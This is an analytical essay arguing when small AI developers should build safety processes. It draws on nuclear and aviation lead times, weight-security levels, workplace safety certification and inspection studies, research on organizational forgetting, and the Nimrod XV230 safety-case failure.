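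One weakness of the aviation comparison is that a charter operator already carries passengers when it starts building its safety system, while some AI developers' models can't yet do much harm. The FAA also required these systems of airlines years before charter operators, which looks more like starting with the firms that carry the most people than making everyone start at once.

### Security of model weights

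Researchers have also estimated lead times for AI firms themselves, in the part of a safety process that protects model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a firm at each level could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals who attack opportunistically and with moderate effort.
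- Level 3: criminal gangs and the firm's own insiders.
- Level 4: the routine operations of leading cyber powers.
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber powers.

Nevo and colleagues listed urgent steps, such as keeping all copies of the weights in a few closely watched systems and giving fewer people access to them. They thought a firm that made these steps a priority could finish most of them within about a year, but Level 5 requires much heavier investment over several years. That investment goes into completely isolated networks and new hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy it, and firms will probably need help from national security agencies. Nevo and colleagues advised starting early because this work takes so long.

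The lead time for security therefore depends on which attacker the firm has to stop. Intelligence services are unlikely to prioritize stealing a model that is a year behind its rivals, so most sub-frontier developers do not need Level 5 today. A firm that publishes its weights does not need to keep them secret, although it still has to stop anyone from tampering with them before release. For the other sub-frontier developers, the relevant work is the part that takes about a year. A firm can do much of that work with purchased equipment and ordinary engineers, which is not true of evaluation or governance.

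### Do these figures apply to an AI firm?

The nuclear and aviation figures are advice and deadlines, and neither the IAEA nor ICAO compared organizations that prepared for a long time with organizations that hurried. The IAEA based its 10 to 15 years on the experience of countries that built large plants, so the figure includes any time they lost to unnecessary delay as well as the time they needed. The agency describes the recommendations in its *Milestones* guide as expert opinion, not a consensus of its members.

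Safety agencies may also tend to favor long preparation. The IAEA's estimate could be biased in either direction, because its statute also requires it to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and a very long estimate would discourage countries. Deadlines such as the FAA's are partly the result of bargaining with the industry. The FAA gave charter operators more time in its final rule than it had first proposed, perhaps because they needed it or because they argued hard for it.

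A software firm can reasonably expect to move faster than any of these organizations. It doesn't need a parliament to pass a law or a ministry to approve its budget, and it can hire people who have done this work at a leading developer. Most importantly, it can practice more often. A nuclear regulator in a new country may judge a single reactor design in a decade, while an AI evaluator can test a new copy of a model every few weeks and quickly find out which tests were misleading.

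Newcomers to nuclear power have one large advantage over AI firms, however. Most buy a design that a more experienced regulator has already licensed, and they can borrow that regulator's rules and have the supplier train their staff. The IAEA still allows them 10 to 15 years. A sub-frontier developer is also following others, and it can read their published frameworks. But it builds its own model, the methods for testing that model are unsettled, and it has no supplier to train its staff.

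I don't think anyone can say how these differences balance out, but the conclusion doesn't depend on an exact figure. In the worked example, waiting becomes the better choice when the lead time falls to three months. To reach that, an AI firm would have to build its process 12 times as fast as the FAA's three years for charter operators. If it were four times as fast, it would take nine months. The chance of needing the process within that time would be 15%, three times the 5% at which the firm should start.

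If an AI firm built its safety processes no faster than a charter operator, starting now would be worthwhile even if only a tenth of the early work proved useful. In that case, the chance of needing the processes within three years would have to be above 50%, and in the example it is 60%. A firm that waited for warning signs would need almost three years' warning to do better than one that started now. The costs in the example are still invented, and Anthropic's account of how long its own safeguards took is closer evidence on the lead time than anything from aviation.

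### Which parts can be hurried

Documents are the quickest part of a safety organization to put in place. Many new nuclear regulators have adopted the rules of the country that supplied their reactor. The IAEA cautions that such a regulator has to keep up with every change the other country makes, and may have to reconcile two systems if it later buys a reactor from somewhere else. The agency also insists that a regulator fully understand whatever it borrows. An AI firm that copied a leading developer's framework would face the same problems.

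The IAEA wants a country's regulator to start with the rules that affect the choice of reactor, and to add much of the detail once the country has picked one. This fits the earlier argument for settling who decides before choosing particular tests.

Developing staff takes longer. The IAEA says that some roles require several years of specialized training and experience, and it wants the operator to fill some senior posts in Phase 2 even though their main work comes in Phase 3 or later. A country can speed this up by hiring foreign experts, sending its own staff to work abroad and paying consultants, and the agency recommends all three. But it also wants the regulator to have staff "capable of absorbing the knowledge transferred", and the government to be able to evaluate its consultants' work. The IAEA has reached Cohen and Levinthal's point about absorptive capacity through practical experience.

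Trained people also leave. The agency warns that a regulator competes for staff with the operator and with industry, and that losing trained staff can endanger the whole program. A sub-frontier developer would be competing for evaluators with the leading developers, which can usually pay more. But new evaluators should become useful sooner than new nuclear inspectors, because AI testing allows frequent practice, while inspectors learn to oversee construction largely on the job.

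Formal authority takes almost no time to create. In a single meeting, a board can give someone the power to stop a release. The IAEA wants the regulator to have its legal powers in Phase 2, years before there is a plant to regulate. It also recommends that the regulator set "hold points" in advance, which are stages of design and construction where work stops until the regulator has checked it. An AI firm could set hold points for training and release.

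Making that authority effective takes longer. The IAEA says that a regulator also needs its own money, competent staff and independence from people with an interest in the outcome. At a small AI firm, the person who can stop a release may report to the person who promised it to customers. Colleagues find out whether the power is real only when somebody uses it. A firm with two major releases a year has few chances to use it, and hiring more people doesn't add any.

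Trust may be the hardest part to build quickly, because it depends on other people. The agency expects the regulator and the operator to start working together in Phase 2, and each to have earned the confidence of the public and officials by the time construction begins. At an AI firm, engineers have to see for themselves whether an evaluator who can delay their releases raises the alarm for good reasons. They can learn this with fairly little risk while the models are weak, since a false alarm then delays a release by a few days and a missed one probably does no great harm. But if the models are so weak that she has nothing real to report for three years, the engineers may learn to ignore her.

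## Trials and matched comparisons of safety management systems

Building a safety process early is worthwhile only if the process prevents some harm once it is running. Nobody has tested whether such processes prevent harm at AI firms, but researchers have tested this at factories, building companies and other workplaces, where many firms adopted the same formal system and many others did not.

That system is OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard that the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 1999. To be certified, a firm must have the same kind of safety management system that airlines run, but for workers' health and safety, and an outside auditor must check it. The standard prescribes procedures rather than results, so if compliance theater is a serious danger, certified firms should have as many injuries as other firms.

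### Certified firms in the United States

Comparing certified and uncertified workplaces can mislead because firms choose whether to apply. If careful firms apply more often, certified workplaces will have fewer injuries even if the standard achieves nothing. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tried to separate this selection from the effect of the standard itself. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016, supplied by some of the world's largest certifiers, with workplace-level injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones.

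Viswanathan and colleagues paired each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how much injuries and illnesses changed at each over the same years. Because they compared changes, lasting differences between the two workplaces don't affect the result. Certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases serious enough for a worker to be transferred or put on restricted duties by 24%.

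The sample was fairly small. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* puts it at roughly 300 certified workplaces. BSI sells certification, and its claim that the research "conclusively" proves the benefit is too strong, because the pairs were matched only on characteristics the researchers could observe. A new plant manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and also replace the worst machines, and this method would attribute the effects of both to the certificate.

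The injury figures also rely on records that employers keep themselves, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* explains. David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, cited the bureau's estimate that its survey captures between 40% and 70% of cases. A constant undercount wouldn't bias the comparison much, but certification might change how carefully a firm records injuries. Better recording would hide part of a real improvement, while a manager anxious to keep the certificate might record fewer injuries.

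Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, studied 211 manufacturers listed on US stock markets. They measured safety by the number of safety violations government inspectors recorded per 10,000 employees. They compared each firm with others of similar size, industry and profitability, starting two years before certification because firms usually need 6 to 18 months to put a safety management system in place. By the year of certification, the certified firms' records improved significantly more than the comparison firms' records.

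Those 6 to 18 months are a much shorter estimate of lead time than the FAA's three years. In the worked example, even a six-month lead time would leave a 10% chance of being caught unready, twice the 5% at which the firm should start. But most of these manufacturers had managed safety for decades, so they were upgrading a system rather than creating one. For the same reason, Lo and colleagues measured how much a certified system improves on an in-house one, and a firm that starts with nothing might gain more.

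Violations are a weak measure of safety. Two years before certification, these firms averaged 0.089 violations per 10,000 employees, compared with 0.641 in their industries. At the certified firms' rate, a company with 10,000 workers would have one violation about every 11 years, which leaves little room for improvement and makes the figure depend on how often inspectors visit. Lo and colleagues also lacked the resources to collect safety data on every listed firm, so they chose the comparison firms by profitability, though they checked that the two groups had similar violation rates beforehand.

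They also found that certified firms' sales began to grow faster than their rivals' only after certification, which suggests that customers were rewarding the certificate itself, as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted. Productivity started to rise earlier, while the firms were still preparing, so the certificate can't explain that early gain. Over four years, the median certified firm's return on assets rose 1.41 percentage points more than the comparison firms'. These are large companies, so the result is weak evidence about whether a start-up could bear the cost.

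Lo and colleagues then asked which firms gained most. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that they have little slack and each step depends closely on the one before. Lo and colleagues measured a firm's complexity by its research spending and number of workers, relative to its assets. They measured coupling by whether its inventories were low or erratic, since spare stock gives a factory time to recover when something breaks. Safety improved more at firms with higher research spending, more workers for their assets, and lower inventories.

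Research spending at a chemical company is a rough sign of complicated production, whereas at an AI firm the research itself creates the hazard. AI firms' heavy research spending therefore doesn't show that they would gain even more from formal controls. The safer conclusion is that complexity is not a good reason to expect formal controls to fail.

### Weaker results from Spain and Iran

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a Spanish government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of which reported that they were certified. Managers told interviewers how many accidents their firms had in the previous two years. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 62. For serious accidents, the figures were 0.8 and 1.3. Neither difference was statistically significant. Certified firms had significantly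 more deaths, 0.59 against 0.05 per 1,000 employees.

Certification was also more common in dangerous industries. About 45% of building firms in the sample reported having the certificate, compared with 29% of organizations in public administration and education. Across 51 branches of the economy, the share of certified firms rose with the rates of minor accidents (correlation 0.63) and serious accidents (0.62). Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues think firms in risky sectors face more pressure to look responsible, and that many adopt the standard mainly as a symbol. This is a case of decoupling, though the survey did not observe what the firms did day to day.

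Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues call the link between certification and safety loose because certification alone explained no more than 0.1% of the variation in accident rates between firms. That figure makes the result sound worse than it is, because accident rates vary for many reasons and even a useful measure may explain little of the total variation. Certified firms had a 13% lower rate of minor accidents, and the difference became statistically significant when the researchers allowed for sector and size, although it remained small.

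Certified firms reported more deaths than uncertified firms in building, metalworking, and mining and manufacturing, but the difference was statistically significant only in mining and manufacturing (2.07 deaths per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.03). Deaths are so rare that a few bad accidents could produce such a gap. The survey also covered a single period, so it can't show whether firms had accidents before or after they adopted the standard.

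The number of certificates also seems too high. The survey deliberately included many large firms, but its sampling figures still imply at least 30,000 certified firms in Spain. Lo and colleagues give the worldwide total for 2009 as 56,251, and Spain is unlikely to have held more than half of them. The interviewers checked answers against outside records where they could, but some managers probably claimed certificates their firms did not have, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

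*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury rate in Iran* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) followed six manufacturers in one province from 1999 to 2009, three of which earned the certificate during that time. It found no overall effect on injuries. At one certified company, the average rate fell from 15.9 to 4.9 injuries per 100 employees after certification, but it had already dropped from 20.3 in 1999 to 15.9 in 2001, the year before certification. Injury rates at the other two certified companies hardly changed.

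Six companies are too few to rule out a benefit as large as the American one. At one certified company, the injury rate varied between 1.6 and 8.8 per 100 employees from year to year, so a 20% improvement would be undetectable. Ghahramani and Summala also suspect that some departments underreported injuries, especially after certification, which would make the true results worse than the recorded ones.

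### Government inspections

All four of these studies rely on firms that chose certification, but governments can choose at random which workplaces to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar uninspected ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness, and the inspected firms were no more likely to close.

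This was not quite a randomized trial, because the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw and lost, and had to find comparison firms themselves. For that reason, the U.S. Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate in a review published under the same title.

A larger study by the same researchers did have the full list. It followed 13,251 dangerous workplaces that were entered between 2001 and 2010 in a lottery the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to choose some of its inspections. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, being chosen for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3% over four years. About 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and for them the reduction was 4%. The result just missed statistical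 significance (p = 0.07).

The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The 4% estimate may be lower partly because it doesn't adjust for later inspections at workplaces that lost the draw. Inspectors visited 24% of those workplaces within the next three years. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so by these estimates the agency spent between $1,400 and $4,300 for each serious injury prevented, not including what employers spent on fixing the problems.

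For an AI firm, the nearest equivalent to an OSHA inspection is an outside test of its models. But OSHA's inspectors can fine an employer, and they know which hazards to look for, such as unguarded machines. Outside evaluators of AI models mostly depend on the developer's permission and are still working out what to look for. The trials show that checks by outsiders with legal power can reduce familiar hazards, even at firms that never asked for help.

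### Why the certification studies disagree

The studies differ in which firms sought the certificate and in how the researchers measured harm.

| Study | Firms that sought the certificate | Measure of harm | Change over time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | US workplaces that were already safer | Injuries that employers recorded | yes | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
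| Lo and colleagues | Large US manufacturers with few violations | Violations that inspectors recorded | yes | Larger improvement than at similar firms |
| Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues | Spanish firms, more often in risky sectors | Accidents that managers reported | no | Slightly fewer minor accidents, more deaths |
| Ghahramani and Summala | Three Iranian manufacturers | Injuries that companies recorded | yes | No overall fall |

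Selection can bias a comparison in either direction. In the United States, safer workplaces tended to seek the certificate, which would make the standard look better in a simple comparison. In Spain, firms in dangerous industries sought it more often, which would make it look worse. I give the most weight to the estimate by Viswanathan and colleagues, who handle this problem best because they measured the same workplaces before and after certification. Their estimate is probably somewhat too high, though, if the firms that applied were also improving in other ways.

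The certifiers may also have differed in quality. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues describe outside audits as often ambiguous and unreliable, and warn that certifiers have a commercial interest in favorable research. Viswanathan and colleagues used records from some of the largest certifiers, which may be more careful than the rest. If so, the 20% applies to firms with careful auditors, and the figure could be much lower for firms with laxer ones. Nobody has yet settled what a serious audit of an AI firm's safety process would involve, so the first auditors will probably vary in quality at least as much.

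Government inspection may also explain some of the difference. Inspectors could still visit American firms after certification, and Lo and colleagues describe US safety rules as stringent. A firm that expects inspections has a reason to make its procedures work. But none of the four studies compared certified firms that were inspected often with certified firms that were rarely inspected, so this remains a guess.

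### Formal roles in young internet firms

The manufacturers in these studies were mostly established companies, and the case for waiting is strongest for small new ones. Burns and Stalker argued in 1961 that firms in fast-changing markets do better with loose structures than with fixed roles and rules. If that is true of start-ups, a safety process could hurt a small AI firm by more than the money spent on the process.

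Sine, Mitsuhashi and Kirsch (2006), in *Revisiting Burns and Stalker*, tested the idea on new internet ventures between 1996 and 2001, when that market was changing about as fast as any. They found the opposite: ventures did better when their founding teams had more formal and specialized roles and devoted more of their people to administration. They had expected this from Stinchcombe's work on why new organizations struggle, since new firms have few rules to begin with, while established firms may need to loosen theirs.

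The study measured the ventures' performance, not their safety, and a head of finance helps a company in ways that a head of model evaluation may not. Experienced founders may also have been more likely both to define their roles and to succeed, which would produce the same pattern. Even so, the study is evidence against the general claim that formality slows start-ups down. It supports naming someone responsible for safety much more than it supports writing a 40-page framework.

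Levie (2010) reviewed 104 models that divide a company's growth into stages. The stages differed between models, and Levie found no empirical confirmation that firms pass through them. Founders sometimes say that their company hasn't yet reached the stage where it needs a structure such as a governance committee, but a sub-frontier developer can't use these models to identify that stage. The review also provides no evidence that a developer should set up a committee in its first year.

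### Rare disasters and early adoption

In the simple model, with the invented costs of the worked example, an AI firm should start a safety process now if it would prevent at least $1.7 million of harm in each month that it is needed. If the process prevented a fifth of the harm, as certification apparently did in American workplaces, the harm without it would have to be at least about $8 million a month. At the 4% found in the inspection lottery, it would have to be about $42 million a month. Those sums are small compared with the harm a pandemic could do, but large compared with the harm that most sub-frontier models do now.

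It is hard to know whether either percentage applies to catastrophes. Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a 20% fall by studying a few hundred workplaces. But suppose each AI firm had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a safety process reduced that chance by a fifth. To detect the reduction by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 35,000 years of combined data from firms with the process and as many from firms without it. With six firms in each group, that would take almost 6,000 years.

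Researchers could count smaller events instead, such as security breaches or successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards. But preventing small accidents doesn't necessarily prevent large ones. Ghahramani and Summala cite a study of South African mines in which a safety rating system failed to reduce deaths. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that choosing inspection targets by injury rates alone misses firms that "expose workers to conditions that have not yet caused grave harm". An AI firm with a clean record may likewise have dangerous conditions that have not yet caused serious harm.

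When a worker gets hurt, the employer often pays through insurance premiums, overtime and lost output, so it has a financial reason to make its safety system work. An AI developer has less reason to do so because most of the harm would fall on outsiders. It could therefore adopt the same kind of procedures as a certified factory but put much less effort into them.

None of these studies compared firms that adopted a safety process before they needed one with firms that waited. The factories already had people working near dangerous machinery. Lo and colleagues accounted for the year each firm was certified, because early adopters may have different motives from late ones, but "early" there means ahead of other firms rather than before the firm faced hazards. The certified workplaces had hazards to find from the start, while evaluators at a sub-frontier developer might find almost nothing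 for years. Whether they would still be good at their jobs when a dangerous model arrived depends on how well organizations retain skills they seldom use.

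## Long-run records of learning and forgetting

Evaluators whose models are still weak have few accidents of their own to learn from. Researchers have studied coal mines, space launches, an aircraft factory and drug makers for long enough to measure how organizations learn from accidents and how fast they forget.

### Learning from other people's accidents

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied fatal accidents in US coal mines from 1983 to 2006 and found that mines learned from their own disasters and from disasters elsewhere. BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon* gives the figures, which cover 938 fatal accidents in a sample of 20,864 mines. For two years after a fatal accident, a mine was about 85% less likely to have another. The protection then faded, and about five years after the accident the mine was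 as dangerous as before. A fatal accident at one mine also lowered the risk at every other mine in the country, but only by 2.5 to 3%.

The smaller effect, a 2.5% cut in risk at every mine, matters more to a firm that has never had an accident. It also prevents more accidents. The whole industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so that cut prevents about one a year. An average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years, so cutting its risk by 85% for two years prevents far less than one.

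The 85% figure also rests on few events. At the average rate, the mines that had just had a fatal accident would have had only seven or eight more fatal accidents in the next two years, although large or dangerous mines would have had more than their share. The cause of the 2.5 to 3% figure is uncertain. Madsen's data couldn't show how mines learned, and the effect on other mines grew stronger three or four years after an accident, probably because regulation tightened. To the extent that it was regulators who learned, a developer not covered by any AI law wouldn't benefit.

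Madsen guesses that a death elsewhere reminds miners to pay more attention to the safety procedures they already have. Such a reminder wouldn't help a firm that has no procedures. This explanation favors building safety processes early and fits the theory of absorptive capacity, but the study's published findings don't compare mines that had experienced safety staff with mines that lacked them.

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared learning from failure with learning from success, using more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they still had 89% of the knowledge they had gained from failures, but only 34% of what they had gained from successes. Madsen and Desai found little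 significant learning from success, though they didn't rule it out in other fields (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

Two space shuttle flights show how differently NASA responded to a success and a failure. In 2002 Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch and completed its mission, and NASA investigated only briefly. In January 2003 Columbia lost foam in the same way, and its crew of seven died. NASA's investigators then went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes.

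A safety team at a sub-frontier developer would mostly have successes. It would test a model and find nothing alarming, and the firm would release the model without incident. If the launch figures apply, the team would learn little from these successes and forget most of what it learned within a year, which is a serious argument for waiting.

There is good reason to doubt those figures, however. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* criticizes a common method in this field, which predicts each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures, and names Madsen and Desai's study as an example. The critics tested the method on 1,000 sets of random data, each with 1,000 events and a fixed 1% chance of failure per event, so no learning was possible. In most of the sets, the method still found statistically significant learning from failure.

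Because of how this method counts successes and failures, a researcher using it would conclude that success makes organizations careless and failure makes them careful. Suppose the first failure comes at event 90 and the second at event 200. Between them, the count of failures stays at one while the count of successes climbs. Every stretch except the last ends with a failure, because it takes a failure to start the next one. Failures therefore always come when the count of successes is at its highest for that stretch.

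The critics also applied the method to real liver transplants in the United States. It showed strong learning from patients' deaths, but only about half as much as when they assigned the deaths at random. They then ran a simpler test of whether a death within a day of one transplant made such a death less likely at the center's next one. The next patient's risk was, if anything, higher, at about 1.9% instead of 1.2%.

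The critics say that their results don't refute the earlier studies. Madsen and Desai let knowledge fade over time in their model, which may reduce the bias. The transplant test also looked back no further than ten operations, or about three months at the average interval, and a hospital might learn something from a long inquiry after that. But the bias pushes toward the result that Madsen and Desai reported, so the gap between 89% and 34% deserves little weight. The coal-mine study seems less exposed to the bias because it traces the risk in the years after a particular accident.

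Blame can also keep organizations from learning from failure. The critics quote Edmondson, a management scholar who asked executives what share of their organizations' failures deserved blame. Most answered 2 to 5%, but they said their organizations treated 70 to 90% as blameworthy. People then hide their failures, and nobody learns from them. An AI firm that wants its engineers to report a near miss, such as a model that almost went out untested, would have the same problem.

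### How fast experience fades

The most precise estimate of forgetting comes from Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting*, which uses Lockheed's records of the labor that went into each L-1011 TriStar, an airliner the company built between 1970 and 1984. Workers got faster with practice, and the 112th plane took about 226,000 hours, a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose while air travel was in a slump and Lockheed was building far fewer planes. They kept rising even after production recovered, and peaked again in 1980. A strike in 1977 didn't explain the pattern.

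Benkard's explanation is that a firm's experience wears away unless it keeps producing. In his model, the firm keeps a fixed share of its experience each month and adds the planes it has just built:

Experience this month = *δ* × experience last month + planes built last month

Benkard estimates *δ* at 0.96, so the firm loses 4% of its experience each month and has 61% of it left after a year (0.96¹²).

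A factory that stops work with the equivalent of 100 planes' experience would have 61 left after one year, 38 after two and 23 after three. Benkard also found that doubling a firm's experience cuts the labor per plane by about 36%. By that estimate, the first plane after a one-year stop would take over a third more labor than the last plane before it, and the first after a three-year stop would take about two and a half times as much.

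Under the formula, a factory that builds two planes a month and loses 4% of its accumulated experience each month levels off at 50 planes' worth of experience, where the gain equals the loss. At one plane a month, it would level off at 25. Steady practice at half the rate therefore still maintains half the experience.

Experience also transferred imperfectly between similar products. In 1978 Lockheed added a shorter version of the TriStar, built in the same plants. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the experience with one version carried over to the other, so the first of the new planes took about 25% more labor than another of the original version would have. He treats 70% as an upper limit on what would carry over to a different aircraft. This suggests that some of what an AI firm's evaluators learn from one generation of models is of little use for the next, even when nobody leaves.

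The table compares the estimates. The half-lives are calculated from the yearly figures, on the assumption that knowledge keeps fading at the same rate.

| Source of the experience | Left after one year | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A coal mine's own fatal accident (Madsen) | nearly all | gone after about five years |
| A coal mine's minor accident (Madsen) | none | about a year |
| Failed launches (Madsen and Desai) | 89% | half gone in about six years |
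| Building airliners (Benkard) | 61% | half gone in about 17 months |
| Successful launches (Madsen and Desai) | 34% | half gone in about eight months |

The minor accidents in the second row initially lowered a mine's risk of a fatal accident by only 7%. Even the large effect of a fatal accident didn't last long, and BYU News reports that Madsen was surprised by how soon the lessons were forgotten. He pointed to staff turnover of 37% a year. At that rate, if everyone is equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the people who were at a mine during the accident are still there five years later.

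Turnover probably explains much of the loss at Lockheed too. Under the company's union contract, senior workers could claim better jobs as they opened up and take over junior workers' jobs during layoffs, so filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into work they didn't know. Few employers have such a rule, so Benkard's 4% figure may be too high for other firms. The figure also measures labor hours, and a team that gets slower doesn't necessarily get less safe.

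### Drift in routines that people use every day

Drug factories are evidence that steady work isn't enough to maintain a safety team's skills, although Lockheed's loss of experience when it built fewer planes suggests that it could be. In *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012) used inspection records from the US Food and Drug Administration to track how closely drug plants around the world kept to their quality routines. Adherence slipped over time, even though workers use these routines every day and the law requires them. Pharma Manufacturing, a trade magazine, reports that the researchers considered this the norm.

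An FDA inspection halted the decline in operational routines. Anand told the University of Illinois News Bureau in *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable* that people "inevitably get complacent about following steps". Mergers made the decline worse because managers were busy settling who was in charge, but a weak firm often improved when a healthier one bought it.

Siemsen says in the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014) that the FDA had only run a pilot of choosing plants by risk, so the timing of most visits probably had little to do with a plant's condition. If the agency had mostly visited plants it already suspected, the link between inspections and adherence would be hard to interpret. He advises companies to renew their own routines with mock inspections that involve senior managers. Richard Manning, an economic consultant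 who comments on the study in the same publication, cautions that it can't show how to avoid the lapses. The plants differed a good deal, and adherence fell more at companies with a single site than at larger ones with several. That is a bad sign for a small AI firm, which has no staff at another site to check its work.

Senior managers' attention to safety also drifts. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory from NASA's Challenger and Columbia disasters, which happened 17 years apart. They argue that a serious error leads an organization to put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency and innovation. The focus on safety then weakens, the other goals regain priority, and another error follows.

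*On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (UT Austin News, 2016) describes a study of 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or having the FDA require a new boxed warning on its label. After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents and did more drug testing, but this caution declined with time.

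These are indirect measures of attention. A company that has just lost a profitable drug may apply for fewer patents because it has less money, and may run more trials because the FDA wants them. The theory predicts this pattern, but it could also occur without any change in managers' views on safety.

Polidoro says that no company in the sample managed to focus on safety while excelling at its other goals. This supports the claim that safety work takes effort away from other work, although a company recovering from a drug withdrawal diverts far more effort than a start-up would spend on a few evaluators. The researchers also list a long period without serious errors among the causes of forgetting. A sub-frontier developer may go its first several years without a serious error, so its managers could lose interest in the safety team even if the team does everything right.

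### How AI firms compare

None of these studies followed an AI firm. Benkard suggests, though he had not tested this, that an industry is prone to forgetting when its work is labor-intensive, individual workers do most of the learning, and many of them leave. Evaluation fits this description only partly, because many tests are software, which stays when people leave. But the judgment needed to interpret an odd result belongs to individuals, and a team of four loses about a quarter of it when one person resigns.

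Documentation and code should make an AI firm forget more slowly than an aircraft factory, while small teams and frequent model changes should make it forget faster. Suppose a team worked on one generation of models, then stopped for a year, and the next generation differed from the last as much as the two versions of the TriStar did. By Benkard's figures, 61% of the team's experience would survive the year and 70% of that would carry over to the next generation, leaving 43%. Successive AI models may well differ more than two versions of one airliner.

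Evaluators have an advantage over miners and aircraft workers, though, because they don't have to wait for their own firm to produce something dangerous. They can practice on stronger models that other developers have released for download. They can also create failures easily. One engineer could train a test copy of a model to have a hidden ability, and the evaluators could see whether they find it. If organizations do learn more from failure than from success, a team may learn more from missing a planted ability than from a dozen clean results.

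The monthly cost in the worked example already covers practice, so forgetting doesn't overturn the case for starting now as long as the practice works. But it does rule out building a process and then leaving it idle. At Benkard's rate of forgetting, a team in the example that finished building in month 18 and then did nothing would keep slightly less than half its experience on average by the time the need arrived, and only 18% if the need came in month 60.

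A firm that can't practice regularly would do better to build some parts of its safety process later. Incident response is the clearest example, since a written plan that nobody has rehearsed for three years is probably of little use. But the firm would still need someone to follow other developers' accidents and work out whether they could happen at the firm too. One or two people could do that and, judging by the coal mines, they would learn a little from each accident.

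Practice also needs an outside check, because the drug plants' routines slipped even though workers used them every day. A small developer may have no inspector, and its managers may lose interest after a few quiet years. It would have to commit to its own checks before that happens, such as a yearly mock inspection by another firm's evaluators.

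## Accident inquiries and fieldwork on safety that exists only on paper

A mock inspection does little good if the inspectors check only that the right documents exist. Those who favor waiting worry that a sub-frontier developer's early process would become compliance theater, which shows conformity to a safety rule without reducing risk. The best-documented example comes from the Royal Air Force, where contractors and officials wrote a safety case for an aircraft and missed the fault that later destroyed it. Researchers studying building sites have described a more ordinary version, in which workers face a growing number of forms and meetings that few of them believe in.

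### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, finished refueling in the air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew had a fire warning. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. Six minutes later the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had escaped and caught fire on a very hot pipe, and enemy action played no part.

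The defense secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate. After a two-year inquiry, he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces its summary, which traces the danger to three design decisions: fitting the hot pipe in about 1969, adding a connected cooling system in about 1979, and permanently fitting air-to-air refueling equipment in about 1989.

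The safety case was the best chance to find these flaws. The work on it ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence (MOD) project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". These included Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, which its engineers had never properly assessed. At handover meetings in 2004, the company's staff gave the impression that they had completed the task and deliberately didn't mention how much was unfinished. The ministry's team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, didn't read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team then rated H73 "tolerable".

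In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The manufacturer had charged several hundred thousand pounds for it.

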